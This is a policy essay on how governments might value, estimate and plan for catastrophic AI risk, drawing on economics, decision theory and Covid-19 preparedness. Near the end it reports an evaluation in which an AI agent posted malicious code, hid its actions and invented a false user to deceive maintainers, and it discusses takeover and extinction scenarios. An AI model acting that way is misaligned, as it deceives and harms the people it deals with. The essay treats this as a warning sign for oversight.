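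Jones cites Covid-19 as evidence that such sums are conceivable. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although Jones concedes that there is little sense that this was the right amount. The economist Judith Chevalier says the core conclusion, that society should invest significantly, seems "incontrovertible". But in *Existential AI risk* (2025), she also observes that Jones does not say who would do the spending.

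The model also leaves out what the money would buy. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Shulman and Thornley could think of at most $10 billion of AI safety and governance work to fund over a decade. Jones estimates how much would be worth spending if money reduced the risk at an assumed rate, while Shulman and Thornley add up the costs of particular projects. A finance ministry would need a list of projects before it could use Jones's number.

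### When the worst outcomes dominate the average

Both calculations limit the harm, because a country can lose no more than all its people. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that without such a limit, the expected loss can become infinite. He named this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $100 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total never stops growing. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks this slowly. If the probabilities fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, later possibilities would add very little, and the total would level off at about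 $1.1 billion.

Weitzman argues that economists should assign a higher probability to extreme losses because they don't know exactly how losses are distributed. If they knew that future losses followed a bell curve of a certain width, they could safely ignore the extremes. But they must estimate the width from limited data, and the true curve may be wider than they think. Once they allow for this, the probability of a loss falls much more slowly as the loss gets larger. Each further loss also does more harm as people approach destitution. In Weitzman's model, for any finite amount of data, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks.

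An analyst can restore a finite answer by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some minimum. Weitzman does this and ties the minimum to the value of preserving civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on a number nobody knows. He adds that ordinary estimates of the value of a life may be much too small for this purpose. That concern applies to figures like Jones's $10 million, which caps the harm in Jones's model.

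William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, one of which is that people regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. Under that condition, society would have to pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when avoiding them is prohibitively expensive, so Nordhaus would treat the outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

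The theorem also requires a fat enough tail. Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that severe falls were common, but that their frequency dropped too quickly with size for the theorem to apply, unless people are more averse to risk than they usually appear to be. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to put an upper limit on how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles.

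Both pieces of evidence are hard to apply to AI. AI has no long physical record like the ice cores used to study climate, and the record of countries that suffered wars and slumps includes none whose population died out. But Nordhaus's objection to infinite harm applies to any disaster, and he also points out that the dismal theorem doesn't include policy. If no available measure could prevent the worst outcome, that outcome should not affect the choice between measures, however much it adds to the expected loss.

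Weitzman and Nordhaus agreed more than their dispute suggests. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. Nordhaus agreed that unlikely disasters sometimes matter a great deal, and listed "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify attention to them. The practical lesson for planners is to recalculate the best policy with more and more extreme scenarios included. If the policy soon stops changing, they can leave out the extremes. If it keeps changing, ministers should know that the result depends on assumptions about the worst case.

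### Does the argument let tiny chances dictate everything?

Critics often complain that anyone who multiplies probabilities by harms can be talked into anything. In the classic example, from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. You find the threat absurd, but you cannot be certain it is false, and the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh your doubts. Maximizing expected value therefore seems to require paying.

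The example works because the stakes have no limit, but they are limited when a government counts only its own living citizens. At $3.3 quadrillion for the whole population, a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk is worth $3,300, and a cut of 1 in 10 to the power of 20 is worth far less than a cent. Shulman and Thornley's approach therefore justifies little spending on tiny cuts in risk, which is a considerable advantage over an approach that counts trillions of possible descendants.

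People ordinarily take a one-in-a-million chance of disaster seriously. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of airline pilots, who rehearse engine failures even though a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours and engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Most people regard this as ordinary prudence. Estimates of the risk from AI are usually much higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

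A commenter on the same essay points out an important difference between aviation and AI. Engineers know how often engines fail, whereas a probability estimated without such evidence could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The commenter would reserve "Pascalian" for tiny probabilities that are more or less made up. The essayist replies that it is better to lower a doubtful estimate and then use it as usual than to dismiss it. That seems right for budgeting, though officials would still have to decide how far to lower the estimate.

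Ignoring every chance below some threshold would be simpler, but officials could then divide a worthwhile safety programme into parts so small that each fell below the threshold, and reject them all. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that the difficulty is general. It imagines a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each exchange looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of living at all. Someone who rejects that final ticket must either turn down a vastly larger gain at some point to avoid a tiny extra risk, or hold that each ticket is better than the one before it, yet the last is not better than the first. Every alternative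 to expected value therefore has some unwelcome consequence, so the mugging does not show that expected value is uniquely flawed.

### What if the money does not lower the risk?

Not knowing how much a policy would reduce the risk is a more serious problem for ministers than Pascal's mugging. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut in risk and Jones assumes a range of effectiveness, but neither has a trial or historical record to support the figure for AI. Success would be hard to recognise even afterwards, because most forecasters expect a decade without a catastrophe anyway.

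A measure could also raise the risk, for instance if emergency powers over AI helped a government impose the tyranny of the "Hyperpower" scenario. If cutting the risk by one in a million is worth $3.3 billion, raising it by the same amount does $3.3 billion of harm.

Supporters can answer that a programme that might not work can still lower the expected risk. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and otherwise does nothing, its expected cut is 0.01 points, worth $330 billion in the worked example. But this argument requires some reason to think the programme is more likely to help than to harm, and a plausible account of how it would work. It is clear how giving officials a tested way to contact every large cloud provider could help, but a proposal to spend 1% of GDP on AI safety would first have to specify what the money would pay for.

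The case is easiest to make for measures that also help in smaller, more frequent disasters. Shulman and Thornley make this argument for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost, even if no engineered virus ever threatened civilisation. AI planners have no similar record of past disasters from which to estimate the odds, but they could make the same kind of case for defences against ordinary cyberattacks.

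### Does the arithmetic exaggerate the future?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives matter as much as present ones, but thinks advocates have overstated the value of reducing existential risk. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) begins with Nick Bostrom's argument that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

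Thorstad first objects that this cut is much larger than it looks. In the calculation, it means a one-in-100-million chance that humanity survives the whole billion years. To have even that chance, humanity would have to keep its risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century, yet many of the same advocates put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A government can do something about the risk in the coming decades, but it has little influence over the risk a million years from now.

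The second is that people who escape one disaster may die in another. Thorstad reworks a published estimate of a $250 billion programme that would lower the risk of human extinction from biological threats by 1% of its starting level. In one version of the estimate, the programme saves a year of life for $18–$50. Allowing for a 20% total risk of extinction each century raises the cost to $7,100–$20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises again, to $35,000–$100,000.

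Finally, the future population may be smaller than advocates suppose. They often assume that humanity will fill the space available to it, but birth rates are falling almost everywhere. If they settled at about 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

Thorstad acknowledges that the value stays high if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Whether that is likely is speculative. However, none of his three corrections weakens Shulman and Thornley's calculation much, because it covers a single decade and a population that already exists. His criticism is therefore a good reason for governments to prefer Shulman and Thornley's version of the argument.

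### Other disasters, other uses for the money

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of money if something else would do more good. Thorstad compares existential risk reduction with global health, where the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. Shulman and Thornley's package, at $400 billion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, would cost about $2.2 million for each American life saved on average, well below the $7 million or more that American regulators are willing to pay. Counting the whole world, it would save a life for about $80,000, or $16,000 if the cut were 0.5 points. The package would be good value for a government that protects its own citizens, but not for a donor who wants to save as many people as possible anywhere.

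AI competes with pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and more ordinary dangers for a share of the national budget, but Jones considers it almost in isolation. If a country spent 8% of its income on reducing AI risk and then 8% on each of several other threats, each further 8% would be a greater sacrifice than the last. It therefore cannot work out the right amount for each threat separately and add them up. Measures against the same threat also reduce one another's value. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 1% risk from engineered pathogens and two measures that would each halve it. The first removes half a percentage point, but the second removes only a quarter of a point, because less risk is left.

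This favours the first money spent on a neglected danger over further money for a well-funded one. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, compared with about $3 billion that the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019. But their AI figure is based on an estimate for 2020, and some of the cheapest opportunities may have been taken since then.

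Countries can also share the cost, since a cut in a global risk protects everyone. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not buy it alone. It would be well worth the price for a group of countries that split the bill, but sharing is difficult because each country would be better off if the others paid.

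## How should a government decide when the odds are disputed?

Calculating an expected value requires a probability, and experts do not agree on one for AI catastrophe. Published estimates run from almost zero to about even odds, so a minister could find an expert to support almost any policy. Some of the gap exists because the estimates cover different events and time periods, but much of the disagreement is real.

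### How far apart are the estimates?

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. The tournament predates today's AI agents, so its figures are now mostly of historical interest.

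Later estimates are higher, though they concern different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For 18 of the 24 AI risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody added new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

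"Catastrophe" in that study meant more than a million deaths, comparable harm to something like democracy, or more than $100 billion in losses, which a single very destructive hurricane can cause. Forecasting tournaments that set a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same date. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most.

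The same experts also estimated the risks if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Estimates of how much policy might help are rare, but the survey did not specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined different ones. A finance ministry therefore could not use the figure to choose between policies.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI models on human ratings and has just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), a takeover would put AI systems in charge of what happens on Earth, and even a president would be powerless to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely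 that many people would die, but a takeover need not mean extinction.

A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. He thought it would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence that AI is becoming more capable very quickly, but weaker evidence of a coming takeover, which would also require systems that tend to resist control and have an opportunity to do so.

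| Who estimated | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | By 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
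| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

In the 2023 figures from the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the mean is more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. If a measure removes a fixed share of the risk, using the mean instead of the median more than triples its estimated value. The estimate also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to almost the same question among the audience at a Harvard event, before the event began. People who attend an event about AI risk are hardly a fair sample, but many expert surveys also rely on volunteers.

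Ministers can use opinion polls to gauge what voters might accept, though not to estimate the odds. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had given a lower figure. In the Quinnipiac survey, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

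The issue may be becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45%. If a government bases its plans on public alarm, the next government may therefore abandon them.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 three researchers at RAND set aside the question of whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. Their leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. It then examined three ways an AI might try:

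- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal. The AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
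- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases would be, and industry could make that much.

The team therefore could not rule out extinction, but concluded that it could not happen by accident. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps without meaning to.

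The RAND study did not estimate how likely any of this is. It also offers little comfort to emergency planners, because it would count a disaster that left 800,000 people alive as survival. Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these risks, replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI which had gained lasting control would not need to act quickly. It could order some people to kill others, or gradually find the survivors itself. The disagreement is partly about whether people could regain control after a collapse. If they could, the survivors in RAND's scenarios might rebuild; otherwise, the difficulty of killing everyone quickly would matter much less.

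### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They examine three ways a forecaster might justify such an estimate.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Extrapolating from the harm AI has done so far would not help either. As titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people fear.

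Another way to estimate the odds is to use a theory. Nobody has observed a giant asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one from physics and thousands of small impacts. The risk from AI depends on technology and politics, and no one has a comparable model of either.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and a good record may not be enough reason to trust it. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and scoring systems barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better.

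They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a guess is not such a reason, even when expressed as a probability. They would therefore reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk, and adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would make it worse. A government that leaves AI alone is also acting on an estimate, namely that the danger is too small to justify doing anything. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus, also defends the use of probabilities. Stating them lets people check who has predicted AI progress well, and officials can use them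 alongside scenarios and other qualitative methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of inconsistency by putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. The principle is reasonable, but its force depends on how much the government is committing to. It is a serious objection to a ban on training large models, but it hardly applies to a risk assessment or a rehearsal, which don't restrict anyone.

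Another of their readers identified a problem that better forecasting would not solve. Officials need to know how a policy would change the risk, which requires some idea of what would happen without it. For an asteroid, the baseline is that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies already try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary business, so it is unclear what "no mitigation" would mean.

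### Choosing without agreed odds

Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. An example with invented losses shows how they work. Suppose AI will be either benign or dangerous, and a government can do nothing, prepare for a disaster or halt development. Preparing adds a loss of 1 and prevents some of the harm. Halting adds a loss of 500 in forgone benefits but prevents the disaster.

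| Policy | Loss if AI is benign | Loss if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Prepare | 1 | 600 | 100 |
| Halt | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Under the maximin rule, a government compares the worst outcome of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are losses of 1,000, 600 and 500, so by this rule the government should halt. The rule doesn't use probabilities, which makes it useful when nobody knows them. But a government following it would still halt even if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was one in a billion.

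A policy's regret is how much more it loses than the best policy for the same scenario, and the minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. If AI is dangerous, the best policy is to halt, which loses 500. Only preparing would lose 600, a regret of 100. If AI is benign, preparing would have a regret of 1. Its largest possible regret is therefore 100, compared with 500 for either of the other policies, so a government following this rule would prepare.

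Calculating expected value does need a probability. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected loss is 1,000p from doing nothing, 1 + 599p from preparing and 500 from halting. Preparing beats doing nothing once p is above about 0.25%, and halting beats preparing only when p is above about 83%.

All the estimates in the earlier table fall between those two thresholds, so people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of fifty could still agree to prepare. The example also makes the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor concrete, because a government that did nothing would be acting as if the chance of danger were below 1 in 400, even if it never wrote down a number.

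Neither conclusion would survive every change in the losses:

| Change to the example | Maximin | Minimax regret | Preparing has the best expected value when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Halt | Prepare | 0.25% to 83% |
| Preparation hardly works (loss of 990 if AI is dangerous) | Halt | Prepare, narrowly | 9% to 50% |
| A halt costs only 50 | Halt | Halt | 0.25% to 8% |
| A halt fails because others build the AI anyway (loss of 900 if AI is dangerous) | Prepare | Prepare | Above 0.25% |
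| The disaster is a thousand times worse (losses of 1,000,000 and 600,000 without a halt) | Halt | Halt | 0.00025% to 0.08% |

Much of the argument about AI policy is about which row of this table is closest to the truth, so two people can agree on the probability of danger and still want opposite policies. If one of them fears extinction and believes a halt would work, the last row applies, and halting is best even if the chance of danger is only 1 in 1,000. The other may expect other countries to carry on regardless, which is the row above, where a halt is never the best policy.

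Adding an option nobody wants can change the result under minimax regret, which is an odder weakness. A permanent ban could be added to the original example, with a loss of 2,000 if AI is benign and 50 if it is dangerous, because a dangerous technology would have brought few benefits to lose. The ban's largest regret is 2,000, the highest of any policy, so the rule rejects it. But its low loss in the dangerous world raises preparation's largest regret from 100 to 550. The largest regret from a halt stays at 500, so the rule now recommends a halt. An official who controls the list of options could therefore influence the decision without changing the facts.

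### When precaution points both ways

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm is real. Cass Sunstein's best-known objection is that the principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each might cause serious harm. Leaving AI alone might lead to a catastrophe. Halting its development might delay medical treatments that would save many lives, or leave the most powerful AI to a less careful country. Emergency powers might help a government entrench itself. People who think the principle provides clear guidance are usually considering only some of these dangers.

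Sunstein's own rule for worst cases, the catastrophic-harm precautionary principle, is narrower. Under it, regulators should give special attention to the most catastrophic risks even when they cannot reliably estimate the probability, but they must also consider what a precaution costs and whether it creates serious risks of its own. Planning around the worst case makes most sense when that case is far worse than the alternatives and the government gives up relatively little to avoid it.

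In the original example, preparation easily passes this test because it costs 1 and reduces the worst loss by 400. The case for halting is much weaker, because a halt would reduce the worst loss by another 100 but cost an extra 499 if AI turned out to be benign. If the disaster were a thousand times worse, the same 499 would avoid almost 600,000 in losses. Sunstein's rule would then favour a halt, provided that the halt would work and would not create a comparable danger.

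In Scientific American, Vermeer rejects a precautionary shutdown, arguing that it makes sense only if people do not care much about the benefits of AI. That goes too far, because a person can value the benefits highly and still give them up if the danger is likely enough or bad enough, as the example shows. His argument is more persuasive as a reminder to count the lost benefits, which the precautionary principle makes easy to overlook.

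### Planning for several futures

Experts on AI disagree about both the probabilities and the models that might produce them, a situation known as deep uncertainty. Planners in other fields have methods for it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast the usual approach, which is to predict the most important threats and then prepare for them, with one that tests measures against many futures and adapts as events unfold. Dutch flood planners, American defence planners and financial supervisors have all used versions of the second approach. It has four main steps:

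1. Write a wide range of scenarios, chosen for their variety and not for their likelihood.
2. Work out how each possible measure would perform in each scenario.
3. Choose measures that do well in many scenarios, and add cheap protection against the worst ones.
4. Agree on signposts, which are observable changes that will prompt a review of the plan.

A government planning for AI catastrophes might find that a round-the-clock contact at every large cloud company helps in most scenarios, while a stockpile of spare electrical transformers helps only in those that damage the power grid. The contacts are close to a no-regret measure, one that helps in many possible futures and does little harm in the rest. The government would have to justify the cost of the transformers as insurance.

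The method does not completely avoid judgements about likelihood. If planners count how many scenarios a measure helps in, they treat every scenario as equally important, so adding ten cyberattacks to the list makes cyber defences look better. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some bias is inevitable and try to make it visible. They chose three either-or distinctions in advance, such as whether the harm was intended, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This makes the selection easier to criticise, though somebody still has to choose the distinctions.

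Planners must also choose a rule for ranking measures. They could favor measures that never backfire, measures that would decide the outcome of a crisis, or measures that have no substitute. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, most such rules produced a similar ranking of government capabilities. If larger studies find the same, ministers could start on the top-ranked measures without first settling how much risk they are willing to take.

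Vermeer, who thinks extinction would be very hard to bring about, recommends two no-regret measures, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research, because both would also reduce lesser harms. Looking for no-regret measures is much less useful for deciding whether to halt AI development, because a halt would have large downsides in some futures and might be essential in others.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

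Signposts partly resolve the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which acting early may waste effort and acting later may be too late. A government can take cheap steps now and delay expensive ones until the evidence is stronger. Whether that is safe depends on how likely the warning is to arrive in time.

The original example shows how much the timing of a warning matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, and a dangerous AI has a 50% chance of giving a warning sign early enough for the government to halt development. For simplicity, there are no false alarms. A government that waits without preparing has an expected loss of 75, while one that prepares as it waits has an expected loss of about 56. Waiting unprepared is better than preparing only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 97.5%. Halting development immediately would bring a certain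 loss of 500.

RAND's four conditions for extinction suggest some possible signposts. Officials could watch for AI systems that gain control of important physical equipment, deceive people to get their help, or keep themselves running without human support. There is already some evidence of deception. Field reports an example that Christiano gave in Toronto, from a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. An AI agent had posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a task. When the software's maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done and created a false user to persuade them that its request was reasonable. RAND's scenarios would require much more than this, since nothing in the account suggests that the agent could have survived without its operators. But a government that had chosen deception of outsiders as a signpost would now have a reason to review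 its plans.

A signpost, like an if-then commitment, can fail if people dispute whether it has appeared. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disputes about thresholds have blocked collective action, and expect similar trouble with thresholds for AI capabilities. A phrase such as "signs of dangerous autonomy" invites such disputes. A named test, with a passing score and an institution responsible for declaring the result, would leave less to argue about. The choice of institution also matters, because a ministry that would have to pay for the response has a reason to keep asking for more evidence.

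## Do advance plans work better than improvising?

No government has had to carry out a plan for an AI catastrophe, so the evidence on whether such plans help has to come from other disasters. Plans have often failed because they were written for a different disaster or because nobody had built what they called for. Capabilities and draft laws prepared in advance have a better record, sometimes even in disasters that nobody expected.

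### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

The first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. In 2019, British and foreign experts had widely believed that it was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic.

Britain's 2019 risk assessment had two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. In one, influenza infected half the population and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease with only one confirmed case in Britain in 2003. They had no scenario for a non-influenza pandemic, although SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made one foreseeable.

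The choice of scenario shaped how officials prepared. They assumed that an influenza pandemic would inevitably make huge numbers of people ill, so they planned to cope with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to stopping the spread. Britain could test people and trace their contacts only when cases were few, so in 2020 it had to build a mass system from scratch. Ministers ordered a lockdown whose side effects nobody had assessed beforehand. Officials virtually abandoned the government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, as soon as they tried to use it.

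Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to write several scenarios for each pandemic risk. The system relied instead on general abilities that officials could adapt quickly. These limits are a reasonable excuse for failing to predict Covid-19 exactly, but the general abilities did not include large-scale testing and isolation, which would have helped against many diseases. Hallett recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios and giving less weight to how likely each one is. She also wants planners to consider how to prevent an emergency, how one emergency could set off another, and whether the country has the means to carry out its plans.

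A worst-case scenario can also distract people during an emergency. Mark Sedwill, Britain's former top civil servant, told the inquiry that the government acted slowly in early 2020 partly because it was too focused on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

After quarantining about 17,000 people during an outbreak of MERS in 2015, South Korea built spare isolation beds and a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, it soon found and isolated people who might spread the virus. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also responded quickly. These are some of the best examples of preparation working, but both countries had recently experienced a frightening epidemic, which may have made officials and the public quicker to act regardless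 of their plans.

### Plans that exist mainly to reassure

Some plans would fail even in the disaster they describe. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), called these "fantasy documents". An organisation with little experience of controlling a danger may write a plan that makes it look competent, whether or not anyone could carry it out. One of Clarke's examples is the oil industry's plan for spills off Alaska, which promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was empty and awaiting repair, and it took more than twelve hours to arrive.

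Between 2008 and 2019, Britain's risk assessments repeatedly cited a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked to see it, she received only interim plans from individual health agencies, and she was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

AI emergencies invite fantasy documents because no official has ever dealt with a loss of control over AI. A natural reply to Clarke is that governments can expose an unworkable plan by rehearsing it. The 2016 exercise Cygnus supports this. More than 950 people from government, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the pandemic was in its seventh week, the vaccine had not yet arrived, and the virus threatened to infect up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants mostly worked from their usual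 offices, and ministers attended simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* concluded from the rehearsal that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". In the exercise, demand overwhelmed local services in social care, health care and the handling of the dead. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some participants had no plan at all.

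The government did not always fix the faults it found. It set up a board to improve readiness for pandemic influenza, but the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. An earlier exercise in 2016, Alice, simulated an outbreak of MERS and produced twelve recommended actions, including a study of South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department assigned none of the twelve to anyone and never completed the study or the comparison. The association representing English and Welsh councils first heard of Alice from the inquiry in 2022.

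Rehearsals also test only the scenario that the organisers choose. No British exercise before Covid-19 rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown. The AI exercises that RAND ran in Europe addressed this by changing the problem halfway through. In each one, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members, who lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer when an open-weight rival to FlowGPT emerged. A plan that depended on the developer's cooperation would have failed in the exercise, but this would have done little harm as long as somebody was then responsible for fixing the plan.

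Cygnus did produce at least one thing that officials could use. Its organisers urged the government to prepare emergency legislation that it could quickly adapt to a real pandemic. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* reports that ministers drafted such a law, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Bill they rushed through the House of Commons in March 2020. The exercise therefore saved time even though it rehearsed a different pandemic, but that doesn't mean the resulting law was good.

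### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

Evidence from one or two countries cannot show whether preparation works, so researchers have compared many. In October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and both later had very large numbers of deaths.

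In early studies, countries with better preparedness scores generally did not have fewer COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with reported deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The relationship was weak, and better scores went with slightly more deaths. By 2022 the index had failed most published tests of this kind, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

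*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the relationship between preparedness scores and death rates in Britain and the major countries of the European Union reversed during the pandemic. At first, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Early death rates may have depended largely on where the virus happened to arrive first, rather than on preparation.

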